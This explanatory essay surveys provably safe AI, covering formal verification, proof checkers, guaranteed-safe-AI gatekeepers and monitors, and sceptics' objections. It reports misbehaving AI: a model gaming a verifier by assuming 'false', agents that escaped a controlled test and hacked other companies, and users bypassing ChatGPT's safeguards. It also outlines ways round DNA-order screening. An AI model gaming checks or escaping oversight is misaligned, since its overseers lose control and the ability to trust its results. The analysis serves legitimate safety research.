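# Provably safe AI design and the direction of frontier development

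## What it means to prove that an AI system is safe

Provably safe AI is an approach in which developers use mathematical proof, rather than testing alone, to show that a system cannot do certain precisely defined things. Engineers have used such proofs for decades on chip designs and small pieces of critical software. There is dispute over whether the approach can work for modern AI, and over whether AI development is moving toward or away from systems whose safety can be proved.

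The evidence on whether AI systems can be proven safe is mixed. AI agents now write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, which used to take scarce specialists a very long time. But the most capable AI systems are neural networks with billions of numerical settings, and their makers cannot explain in any detail why a network gives one answer rather than another. Some people doubt that anyone can define "harm" precisely enough to prove anything about it, and some doubt that companies in a race would accept the delay that proofs would cause. Much of the disagreement is also about words, because "proving an AI safe" can mean proving something about the network, its output, or the equipment around it.

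### Testing and proving

Suppose a bank needs a program that moves money between accounts and never leaves anyone with a negative balance. A programmer writes this:

```
transfer(payer, payee, amount):
    if amount <= balance[payer]:
        balance[payer] = balance[payer] - amount
        balance[payee] = balance[payee] + amount
```

A tester tries a few thousand transfers, some for more than the payer has. The program blocks those and carries out the rest, and no balance falls below zero.

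A proof starts from an exact statement of the requirement: if no balance is negative before a transfer, no balance is negative after it. There are two cases. If the amount exceeds the payer's balance, the program changes nothing and the requirement holds. Otherwise the payer ends with the old balance minus something no larger than it, which is at least zero. The payee ends with the old balance plus the amount, and here the proof breaks down, because nothing in the program rules out a negative amount. Someone who "pays" minus 50 to an account holding 20 passes the check, gains 50 and leaves the other account at minus 30. The tester never thought of that. Once the programmer adds the condition that the amount must be at least zero, the payee's new balance is the sum of two numbers that are not negative, every other account stays as it was, and the proof covers all possible transfers. (If payer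 and payee are the same account, the subtraction and the addition cancel.)

Trying every possible input would also amount to a proof, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out for functions with a finite set of inputs, but there can be too many inputs to try. Dijkstra (1970) gives the classic calculation in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The transfer program takes two balances and an amount, each 64 bits long, so it has 2^192 possible inputs.

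Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. He also concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use a mechanism's internal structure, as the proof above used the two branches of the program. This matters more in larger systems, because if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of about p^N. A system of five thousand components, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, has less than a 1 percent chance of being correct as a whole.

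Testing yields statistical evidence, provided that future conditions resemble the test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (This is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without failing.) The inference no longer holds if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. It is weaker still against an adversary who searches for an input that causes failure. The paper notes that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

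The proof about transfers has gaps of its own, though. A program that never moves any money meets the requirement, and so does one that sets every balance to zero. The bank would also have to require that the payer loses exactly what the payee gains, and that only the payer can order the transfer. The proof also relies on ordinary arithmetic, in which two positive numbers have a positive sum. On a computer that stores whole numbers in 64 bits, a sum that is too large can wrap around to a negative number. And if two transfers of 80 run at the same moment on an account holding 100, both may pass the check before either subtracts, which leaves minus 60. Dijkstra had encountered the objection about arithmetic, and answered that whoever writes a proof should state, as premises, the properties that the machine's operations must have.

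### What a proof rests on

A careful reader can check an argument about four lines of code, but doing so for a hundred thousand lines is impractical, so computers do the checking. *Formal verification* means using machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the mathematical model covers, not only in the cases someone has tested. The *specification* states exactly what the system must or must not do. A *proof checker* is a small program that confirms each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote it.

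Checkers can be small because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a miniature. Take two statements, x and y, each true or false, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A search program reports that no choice of x and y meets all four conditions, and supplies a certificate of two lines. The first line is that x must be true. If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would fail. The second line is a contradiction. With x true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails. Each line lists the conditions to use, in order, so the checker doesn't have to search. Real certificates are far longer, but each line is about this simple to check.

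Proof is attractive for AI because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and people can easily check its proofs whatever its goals. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their case on this in *Provably Safe Systems*. The argument is right about mathematics, but a checker is a program running on a machine, and it confirms only the theorem it was given. A proof means what it seems to mean only if the checker, specification, hardware and assumptions are all right. Together, these are called the *trusted base*.

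An episode from April 2026 shows the limits of such a proof. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a compression library, in Lean, a programming language that is also used to write and check proofs. They had also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then tried to break the program with more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs. One was in the part that reads the headers of ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on and that every proof about such a program assumes is correct.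 The absence of memory errors in the program's own code is a test result, not a proof, though the test was severe.

Checking a proof can also go wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The security firm had found an operation for cutting up text on which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code disagreed. One gave an empty string and the other gave the entire original. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's core checker, called its kernel, was not at fault. The proof used an option that accepts the results of compiled code unchecked, which means the compiler must be trusted too. Lean's command for listing a proof's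 assumptions shows that the option was used. Users can guard against faults in the kernel itself by running a proof through several independently written kernels. Lean (2026) lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean.

Verification tools regularly turn out to have faults. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, reports defects in three proof checkers and five solvers (the programs that search for answers and certificates) that could lead them to accept or assert something false. In his own system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, verified checkers examine the certificates, and a human reads only the specifications. He also describes how agents cheat. In one case he cites, a model learned to insert "false" as an assumption, which let the verifier derive any statement. When Philipp's project planted defects to test its own defenses, none got past the verified checkers,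 but the tools that police the agents' work let defects through in six places, which the project has since repaired. The system can stop agents from altering a specification after review, but it cannot correct a mistake the reviewer missed, so the program will meet the mistaken requirement.

### Why a trained network is different

The proof about transfers relied on a condition that a programmer had written. A neural network contains no such lines of code. Its developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, then adjust billions of numbers using enormous amounts of data until the outputs improve. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies that train the largest models, and in *The Urgency of Interpretability* he contrasts these models with ordinary software. He writes that an app does something because a person programmed it to, whereas nobody can say precisely why a generative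 model chooses one word over another.

Developers can read every number in an AI model and state theorems about its arithmetic. But they lack the kind of structure Dijkstra asked for, with meaningful intermediate steps that a person or a proving program could reason about one at a time.

Even with that structure, there would be no full specification to prove. People train networks largely for tasks they cannot define. Nobody knows how to define a picture of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, for example. A collection of labeled pictures stands in for the definition, but it covers only those pictures. Chatbot behavior is even harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate proof, consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that may appear nowhere in the conversation. One could require instead that the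 chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would take a reliable way of reading beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Narrower requirements are much easier to specify. Engineers routinely write exact specifications for robots that must not collide with anything and for drone controllers that must stay within a safe region.

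### Three things a proof can be about

One can try to prove something about **the network itself**. The claim could be modest, such as that an image classifier keeps its label whenever no pixel changes by more than a small amount, or extremely ambitious, such as that a language model never helps anyone build a weapon. Either proof has to work directly with the network's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro, though confident in proof, mostly do not propose this. They expect that powerful systems with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models seem far too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would instead help find the algorithms, write the code and discover the proofs.

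A proof can instead be about **what the network produces**. If an AI system writes the transfer program, the proof about balances given above holds regardless of who wrote the code, even if it was a saboteur. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents that write and verify security software, relies on this independence. The idea extends to plans and designs. A developer could place a *gatekeeper*, a verified component that lets an output take effect only if it passes a safety check, between the AI and the world. Code is easier to check than most outputs because the rules of a programming language determine what a program does. For a new drug, the requirement might be that the molecule is not toxic to people, and proving this would take a *world model*, a mathematical description of the environment, that includes human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect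 model of physics would not supply the facts about those cells.

Or the proof can be about **the software and hardware around the network**: access controls, data connections, the operating systems of the machines on which it runs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose network equipment with a proof that no AI agent can upload more than a set amount of data, and configurations under which agent A can communicate with agent B but not with agent C. None of this requires anyone to understand the network. It also leaves open what A tells B, and whether the permitted amount of data is enough to do damage. Gekker and colleagues accept that verification cannot remove every risk, and argue that securing the parts people can define is worth a great deal anyway. (One of them co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents, an interest the paper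 discloses.)

Much of the disagreement over provable safety comes from people talking about proofs of different things. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that proving a general AI system safe would be impossible even if somebody managed to build a safe one. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real system would never veer far from its initial goal. Both claims are about a whole adaptive system operating in the world, so an advocate of provable safety cannot rebut them by citing a proof that a program has no memory errors.

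But some of the conflict is real. Tegmark and Omohundro want drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines to operate only when given a proof of safety. Someone would have to write down what "safe" means for a strand of DNA, and the sceptics' doubts apply directly to that definition.

### The developers and the four positions

These systems come mostly from a few *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dalrymple and colleagues observed that these companies rely on testing and red-teaming before a release, and argued that this is not enough. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior.

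There are four main positions on what developers should do. Tegmark and Omohundro, among others, would allow powerful AI to operate only with a proof of safety. Sceptics hold that proof cannot cover the risks that matter. A third group wants developers to build systems that predict or compute but do not act. The fourth position, which is closest to developers' present practice, combines training, testing and layered safeguards. Its supporters usually rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

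## The case for requiring proof

The argument for requiring proof comes from computer security, where engineers assume that somebody is looking for the flaw they missed. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to match and then surpass the best human hackers, and they expect some of these systems to be hostile or to work for hostile people. They don't think training a model to behave well is enough. They cite a theoretical result that any training method that makes bad behavior rarer without eliminating it leaves the model open to users who search for the right prompt. One careful developer can't protect everyone either, because other people can run leaked or openly released models. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) leaked within a week.

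Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI systems will be far better than people at finding flaws, and some of these will be hostile or under the control of hostile people.
2. If a system has no proof of safety, there is some way to make it do harm.
3. A capable enough adversary will find that way and use it.
4. Nothing, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically or physically impossible.
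5. So only systems with a proof of safety are safe against such adversaries.

Premise 1 gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents had escaped from a supposedly controlled test and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark called this a canary in the coal mine. By his account, the AI spent four and a half days on its task before working out that its best route was to break out onto the open internet. The episode shows that AI systems can find gaps their overseers missed, but it leaves open whether anyone could have stated and proved the property that would have closed them.

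If the real machine matches the mathematical description in the proof, premise 4 is sound, so proof is sufficient for safety. The claim that proof is the *only* path to safety depends on premises 2 and 3, which are weaker.

### From sufficient to necessary

Tegmark and Omohundro support premise 2 with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. (His better-known incompleteness theorem is a different result.) A simpler argument is that a computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could list every state it can reach and check each one. If none is unsafe, the list is a proof of safety; otherwise, there is a way to do harm.

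But this shows only that a proof exists, not that anyone could ever write it down. Even the few lines of code that moved money between accounts had 2^192 possible inputs, and a list of them would have more entries than the Earth has atoms. So a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a cleverer opponent can fake. This is a good reason to want a proof, but it supports only the claim that people need proof to *know* they are safe, which is weaker than the claim that only proof makes them safe.

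Premise 3 has a different problem. Suppose a server lets in anyone who enters a secret key of 128 random bits. The statement "nobody without the key can get in" is false, because an intruder might guess the key. Everyone knows about this flaw, but trying every key at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10^19 years, and intelligence does not help anyone guess random bits. The engineers could instead prove that an intruder with a given number of guesses has only a tiny chance of success, which would be a good guarantee.

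Most real encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard. Its security proofs usually show only that anyone who breaks the system could also solve one of these problems. Tegmark and Omohundro hold up cryptography as a model for thinking about adversaries. Yet people trust its methods partly on evidence rather than proof, since decades of attacks on the underlying problems have failed.

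There may also be no path. If *On Controllability of AI* is right that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe, and the five steps above are also right, then nobody should build such systems.

Tegmark and Omohundro vary the strength of their claim. Their title calls provably safe systems "the only path" to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can). Later they call proof "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk, and elsewhere perhaps the only *guaranteed* solution. The last version is close to true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. They also say that advocates of other approaches owe an explanation of how they would guarantee success, though many of those advocates claim only to reduce the risk. The argument is still substantial, because when an attacker can search for flaws much harder than the defenders can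 and one failure would be catastrophic, a proof of the right property is worth far more than a long record of passed tests.

### Code that carries its own proof

Ordinarily, someone who runs a stranger's program has to trust the stranger. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed an alternative called *proof-carrying code*. It works like this:

1. The computer's owner publishes a specification, for example that a program must never read memory outside its own area.
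2. The supplier writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and sends both.
3. The computer works out from the program what would have to be true for it to meet the specification. Its proof checker then confirms that the proof establishes exactly that.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs. Otherwise the computer refuses it.

Tampering with the program in transit cannot make the computer accept one that violates the specification. The computer rejects an altered program unless the proof still fits it, in which case the program still meets the specification. The computer can keep a record of the programs it has checked, so it has to check each one only once.

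Early work proved modest properties of programs, such as never treating one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to powerful AI. This requires discovering a good algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and finding the proof. People would control the specification, with AI helping them spot omissions, and AI would do the other three tasks. AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker.

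This division of labor makes sense because the work of finding a proof grows much faster with its length than the work of checking it. Suppose each extra symbol doubles the number of possible proofs. There are then about a trillion candidates with 40 symbols, but checking any one of them means reading 40 symbols. Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, has a checker of about 300 lines of Python whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding proofs also becomes much easier if one can split the problem. Two separate proofs of 20 symbols each have only about two million candidates between them. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expected language models, which can suggest sensible intermediate goals, to become good at finding proofs. (The verified zlib library is one sign that they were right.)

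One objection is that nobody can yet specify "don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many useful specifications are much easier, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even easy specifications need care. As an example of poor security, Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have been valid, but it would not have protected against someone guessing the code.

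The hardest part of the plan is turning a neural network into code that anyone can verify. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and that being hard to read doesn't contribute to that power. Once a network has learned a task, ordinary software could in principle do the same job just as fast. One AI would therefore learn the task, and another would study the trained network, extract the algorithm and rewrite it as code with a proof.

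Tegmark (2023) described a small success in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given three months after the paper. He and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated method then analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same task, adding digit by digit and carrying where necessary. They translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

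Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm and an exact definition, but nobody can write down either for giving good advice. He expects that most of a language model's parameters store facts, and that the algorithms worth proving things about are a much smaller part that researchers could separate out. If he is right, the task is smaller than it looks, but adding binary numbers is weak evidence that he is. Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that an AI that can turn all its own knowledge into readable code may have to be an AGI already, and by then it may be too late. This is one reason they favor having a separate AI study the network.

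### Hardware that refuses unproved code

A proof checker protects only the people who use it. Someone with a stolen model could run it on a computer without a checker. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build the check into the hardware. A chip would run a program only if the program carried a proof that it met the chip's specification, so the thief would need a chip without this check.

The same idea applies to machines that act on the physical world. A *provable contract*, in their terminology, is a rule that secure hardware checks before a device acts. A contract could require an AI to stop working after a certain date or outside a certain area. It could also require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could shut down every system under such a contract by no longer issuing them. Other contracts would govern who may change the rules and how, for example by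 a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who want to release an engineered virus. The terrorists need an AI to design it, chips to run the AI, a machine to make the DNA and drones to spread the virus. If each of these requires its own proof, the attack can fail at any stage. A mistake in one specification therefore need not let the attack succeed, although the same mistake in all of them might.

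It is harder to prove things about physical devices than about programs. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a malicious chip with a hidden capacitor that a rare instruction charges until it opens a backdoor. They propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys, but this gives an attacker a way to disable the device. Proving that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack is on their list of open problems. Chips already in use enforce nothing, and manufacturers might decline to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard binding on all providers of powerful hardware.

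They compare this policy to drug regulation, in which a company must show the US Food and Drug Administration that a product is safe before selling it. But drug companies do this with clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence from a sample of patients, not mathematical proof. Tegmark's proposal in his talk fits the comparison better. He said AGI should be illegal without at least *quantitative* safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures on how often it causes side effects.

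### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a framework called *guaranteed safe AI*. It covers approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof that a system always meets its specification or an upper bound on the probability that it fails to.

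Advocates of provably safe AI argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than regulators having to find the danger first. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already face strict certification, and advocates see no reason to ask less of AI systems that could do as much damage. They don't set an exact threshold, but they expect tests alone to become increasingly inadequate once systems substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously.

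Advocates of requiring proof also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers achieved this without machine-checked proofs, so the example supports theory and numerical safety standards more than proof.

Two other arguments are more practical. Thorough testing costs money for every new system, which tempts developers to cut corners. But developers can reuse specifications and verification methods, so the *safety cost*, the time, money or performance a developer gives up by choosing the safer design, might fall with each system. Rivals who do not trust each other can also check the same proof, much as inspections have helped states agree on nuclear treaties.

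The framework has a compact mathematical form with four parts:

- The AI system is a policy π. Given everything the system has observed and done so far, π gives the probabilities of its possible next actions.
- The world model m takes the present state of the world and an action, and gives the probabilities of what happens next. Where nobody knows the probabilities, m gives a whole set of possible distributions.
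- The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, for example the probability that π causes a blackout according to m.
- The verifier V calculates or estimates this number and returns a range of values for it.

The system is acceptable if the whole range lies within permitted limits, such as between zero and one in a million.

Each component can be crude or ambitious. The paper ranks the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how practical they are. The table lists some of them.

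| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect, fully audited by human experts | 4: models proved to be faithful simplifications of physical laws; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | 3: exact, handwritten rules for limited properties; 5: rules composed by AI from parts that people have audited | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
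| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 2: a standard set of tests | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failure; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered; 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another. If a level 9 verifier proves that failure is extremely unlikely inside a level 1 simulator, the proof applies only to the simulator, and the real world may be quite different.

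A gatekeeper can use these three components to check the plans of a network that nobody can read.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed using AI to build most of the gatekeeper. Some models would help human experts write the world model and the specification. Others would search for proofs, and a small, formally verified checker would examine the results. Further training would adapt the original AI until its behavior was easy to verify. People would still have to audit the world model, because the proofs assume it is correct.

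### A power grid controller

Dalrymple wrote this proposal for ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA (2024) gave balancing an electricity grid as an example of a task a gatekeeper could supervise. On a hypothetical grid much simpler than any real one, a neural network schedules a region's power stations and batteries one hour at a time.

The world model describes what can happen in the next hour. Demand will be between 9,600 and 10,300 megawatts. The model gives no probabilities within this range, so the verifier has to assume the worst. Two power stations can fail, A with 800 megawatts and B with 600. Each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the hour, independently of the other. (A real model would also need power lines, weather, the physics of generators and the people who operate them.)

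The specification requires that the probability of a blackout during the hour not exceed one in a million, where a blackout means that demand exceeds available supply.

The network proposes a schedule that makes 10,950 megawatts available, including A and B. The verifier checks what happens if either fails. Losing B leaves 10,350 megawatts, enough for even the highest demand, but losing A leaves 10,150, which could be 150 too few. The verifier can therefore prove only that the probability of a blackout is at most 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the allowed limit. It rejects the schedule and returns a counterexample in which A fails while demand is 10,300 megawatts.

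The network then adds 200 megawatts from batteries, for a total of 11,150. Now the grid can lose either station. Losing both would leave 9,750 megawatts, which might not be enough, but the probability of losing both is at most 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. The schedule passes and the gatekeeper sends it to the power stations.

This result depends on the stations failing independently. If a single storm can knock out both, the probability of losing both could be as high as 1 in 10,000, and the second schedule would fail the check as well. The proof would not reveal this mistake, but it would include the assumption as an explicit premise, which an engineer or regulator could challenge. Dalrymple and colleagues count this openness among the main benefits of their approach.

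The specification's one-in-a-million limit is also less strict than it sounds, because if every hour's schedule only just met it, the chance of a blackout over a year could be close to 1 percent. Dalrymple's own example of a specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A controller that does nothing meets this requirement perfectly, like the bank program that never moves any money, so the grid's owner would have to specify good performance separately.

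Sometimes the network will find no acceptable schedule, or the verifier will not finish in time. Switching off the controller would be dangerous, as it would be in a moving driverless car. The grid therefore needs a backup controller that is less efficient but provably safe in a wider range of conditions. It might keep large and expensive reserves running at all times. A monitor also compares incoming measurements with the world model. If demand rises to 10,500 megawatts, the 11,150 available are still enough, but the proof covered demand only up to 10,300. The proof no longer applies, so the monitor switches to the backup.

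A safety guarantee weakens the longer it has to last. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose each step lasts five minutes and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability is then 99.97 percent for a day (288 steps), but only 90 percent for a year (about 105,000 steps). They therefore suggest approving systems for a limited period, after which any system that fails to pass verification again would shut down or switch to a safe mode.

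Another option is to try to verify the network itself once, before it runs the grid, instead of checking every schedule. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 update of Dalrymple's proposal, says a direct proof may be out of reach for a network that controls a power grid. Ammann, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, considers *neural certificates* a promising alternative. The idea comes from Lyapunov functions, which assign a number to every state of a system, like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. Suppose the number never rises while the controller is running. If the grid's number starts below 5 and every blackout state has a number above 5, the grid can never reach a blackout. Finding such a function by hand is hopeless for a complex system, but AI can learn one. A small, trusted program then only has to check that the number never rises.

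Dalrymple originally wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and she now puts more weight on making society resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. She still expects AI to make formal verification possible on a much larger scale, though she says that how much it helps will depend on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. She argues that as these systems take over the search for proofs, people will be left trusting the specifications and the assumptions around them, which they will need to audit carefully. For the imaginary grid, someone would have to ask whether one storm could hit both power stations.

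## The case that proof cannot reach the risks that matter

The safety proof for the imaginary power grid failed if one storm could hit both stations. Sceptics think nearly every serious risk from AI depends on assumptions of this kind, and that nobody could find and check them all. In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher speaking for himself, argued similarly in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. He maintains a tool that, by his estimate, about a million developers use to check programs against stated properties. Ammann replied to both men in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and Omohundro did so in online comments.

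### Symbols and the world

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. As Dickson tells it, this guaranteed that the landing program would not fail because of faults in its own code. The engineers proved nothing about the physical business of landing, or even about what a defective transistor might do to the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. If verification removed every software failure and nothing else, the failure rate would drop from 50 percent to about 40. (The historical rate includes missions from the 1960s, so it says little about the odds of any one modern lander. Dickson's point needs only the proportion.)

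Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model of the world, and replies that the model only has to be true, which is easier than being exact. Nobody can predict the wind at the moment a lander arrives, but engineers could assume that it will blow at between 0 and 25 meters per second, and prove that the lander copes with every speed in that range. Specialists call such a description a *sound overapproximation*, because it allows for everything that can happen and for some things that can't. The grid's world model treated demand the same way. This also answers Dickson's complaint that a proof would need complete measurements of the starting conditions, since a range can cover conditions nobody measured.

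But a range can also be too wide. If the engineers allowed for winds of 500 meters per second, no lander would pass. A useful range has to include the real conditions and still leave some design that works. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, called it "risible" to claim that this is feasible. That is too strong for wind or electricity demand, where engineers can use long records to set the limits. It is much more plausible for a financial panic or a new disease. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned entirely in simulation. The designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat all the beginners it played but none of the advanced players. As she acknowledges, nobody certified how far the springs could differ from real rubber, so the example is evidence that a crude model can be good enough to win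 games, but it is little evidence about guarantees.

Her second line of defense is a monitor with a backup, like the grid's. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This is unfair to guarantees that hold only under stated conditions, because a monitor can check those conditions. However, a monitor helps only if there is time to act on what it detects. A grid can fall back on expensive reserves within minutes, but nobody can recall a virus once it has been released.

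Omohundro answers that engineers connect symbols to the physical world every day. Chip designers follow rules that give strong assurance that the chip will work. Bridge designers have equations and tables of material properties, and in a discussion of Dickson's essay Omohundro suggested writing such rules in Lean, so that an AI could supply each new bridge design with a proof that it obeys them. Another commenter objected that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, while someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and search for a case the rules fail to cover. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this is why a higher standard is necessary. But the objection seriously weakens his answer, because the case for requiring proof starts from a capable and hostile adversary, and rules learned from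 honest engineers' mistakes offer little protection against one.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann would use cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but she accepts that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. So although the proof is still easy to check, checking the machine may require the intensive physical inspections that Dickson predicts.

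### What counts as dangerous DNA

The longest dispute is about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that an AI for biochemical design should release only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus will do would require simulating the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for being unusually simple, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

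Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. But their published wording is broader than his reply suggests, so the critics had reason to object. There are also at least three narrower proposals, which should be assessed separately.

The simplest is a machine that provably refuses to make certain listed pathogens, which a commenter on Dickson's essay took to be the actual proposal. A program that compares each order with a list is easy to write, and it is quite possible to prove that the program never lets a match through. But many different DNA sequences can produce the same protein, because DNA spells out proteins in groups of three letters and most of a protein's building blocks have several spellings. Even a short protein of 100 building blocks typically has more than 10^40 spellings, so no list could hold them all. The program could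 translate each order into protein first and compare the proteins. An attacker might then swap a few building blocks without spoiling the protein, or order harmless-looking fragments from several machines and join them afterwards, and the specification would need more biology to cover each case.

In Omohundro's own version, the machine makes only sequences on a permitted list, which a biosafety board might draw up. It would reject a respelled sequence because the new spelling is not on the list. The proof would show that the machine follows the list, and the board would judge from ordinary evidence which sequences are safe. The drawback is that researchers constantly need sequences that nobody has made before, and they would have to wait for approval.

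Ammann proposes to test directly whether a virus can infect human cells. For each pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, the test would calculate whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation covers only a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair allows entry, she argues, the virus cannot infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, because an overapproximation usually rules out some safe cases. But it is sound only if it covers every route to harm. Herpes simplex needs several of its proteins working together to enter a cell, so checking one pair at a time could miss it. DNA that codes for a poison doesn't have to enter human cells at all to cause harm. Ammann says the wider defense system she would build around the test, which includes stores of antibodies, is too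 hard for current capabilities.

So the objection works against demanding proof that a piece of DNA is safe, but not against proving that a machine follows a list. Such a machine would be much better than one that makes whatever anyone requests.

Another commenter on Dickson's essay explained why the first kind of claim is much harder to prove. One can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a description of that database and of every other system the program might reach. This is difficult even for computers, whose behavior people can describe exactly, and harder for living things, whose behavior they can describe far less exactly.

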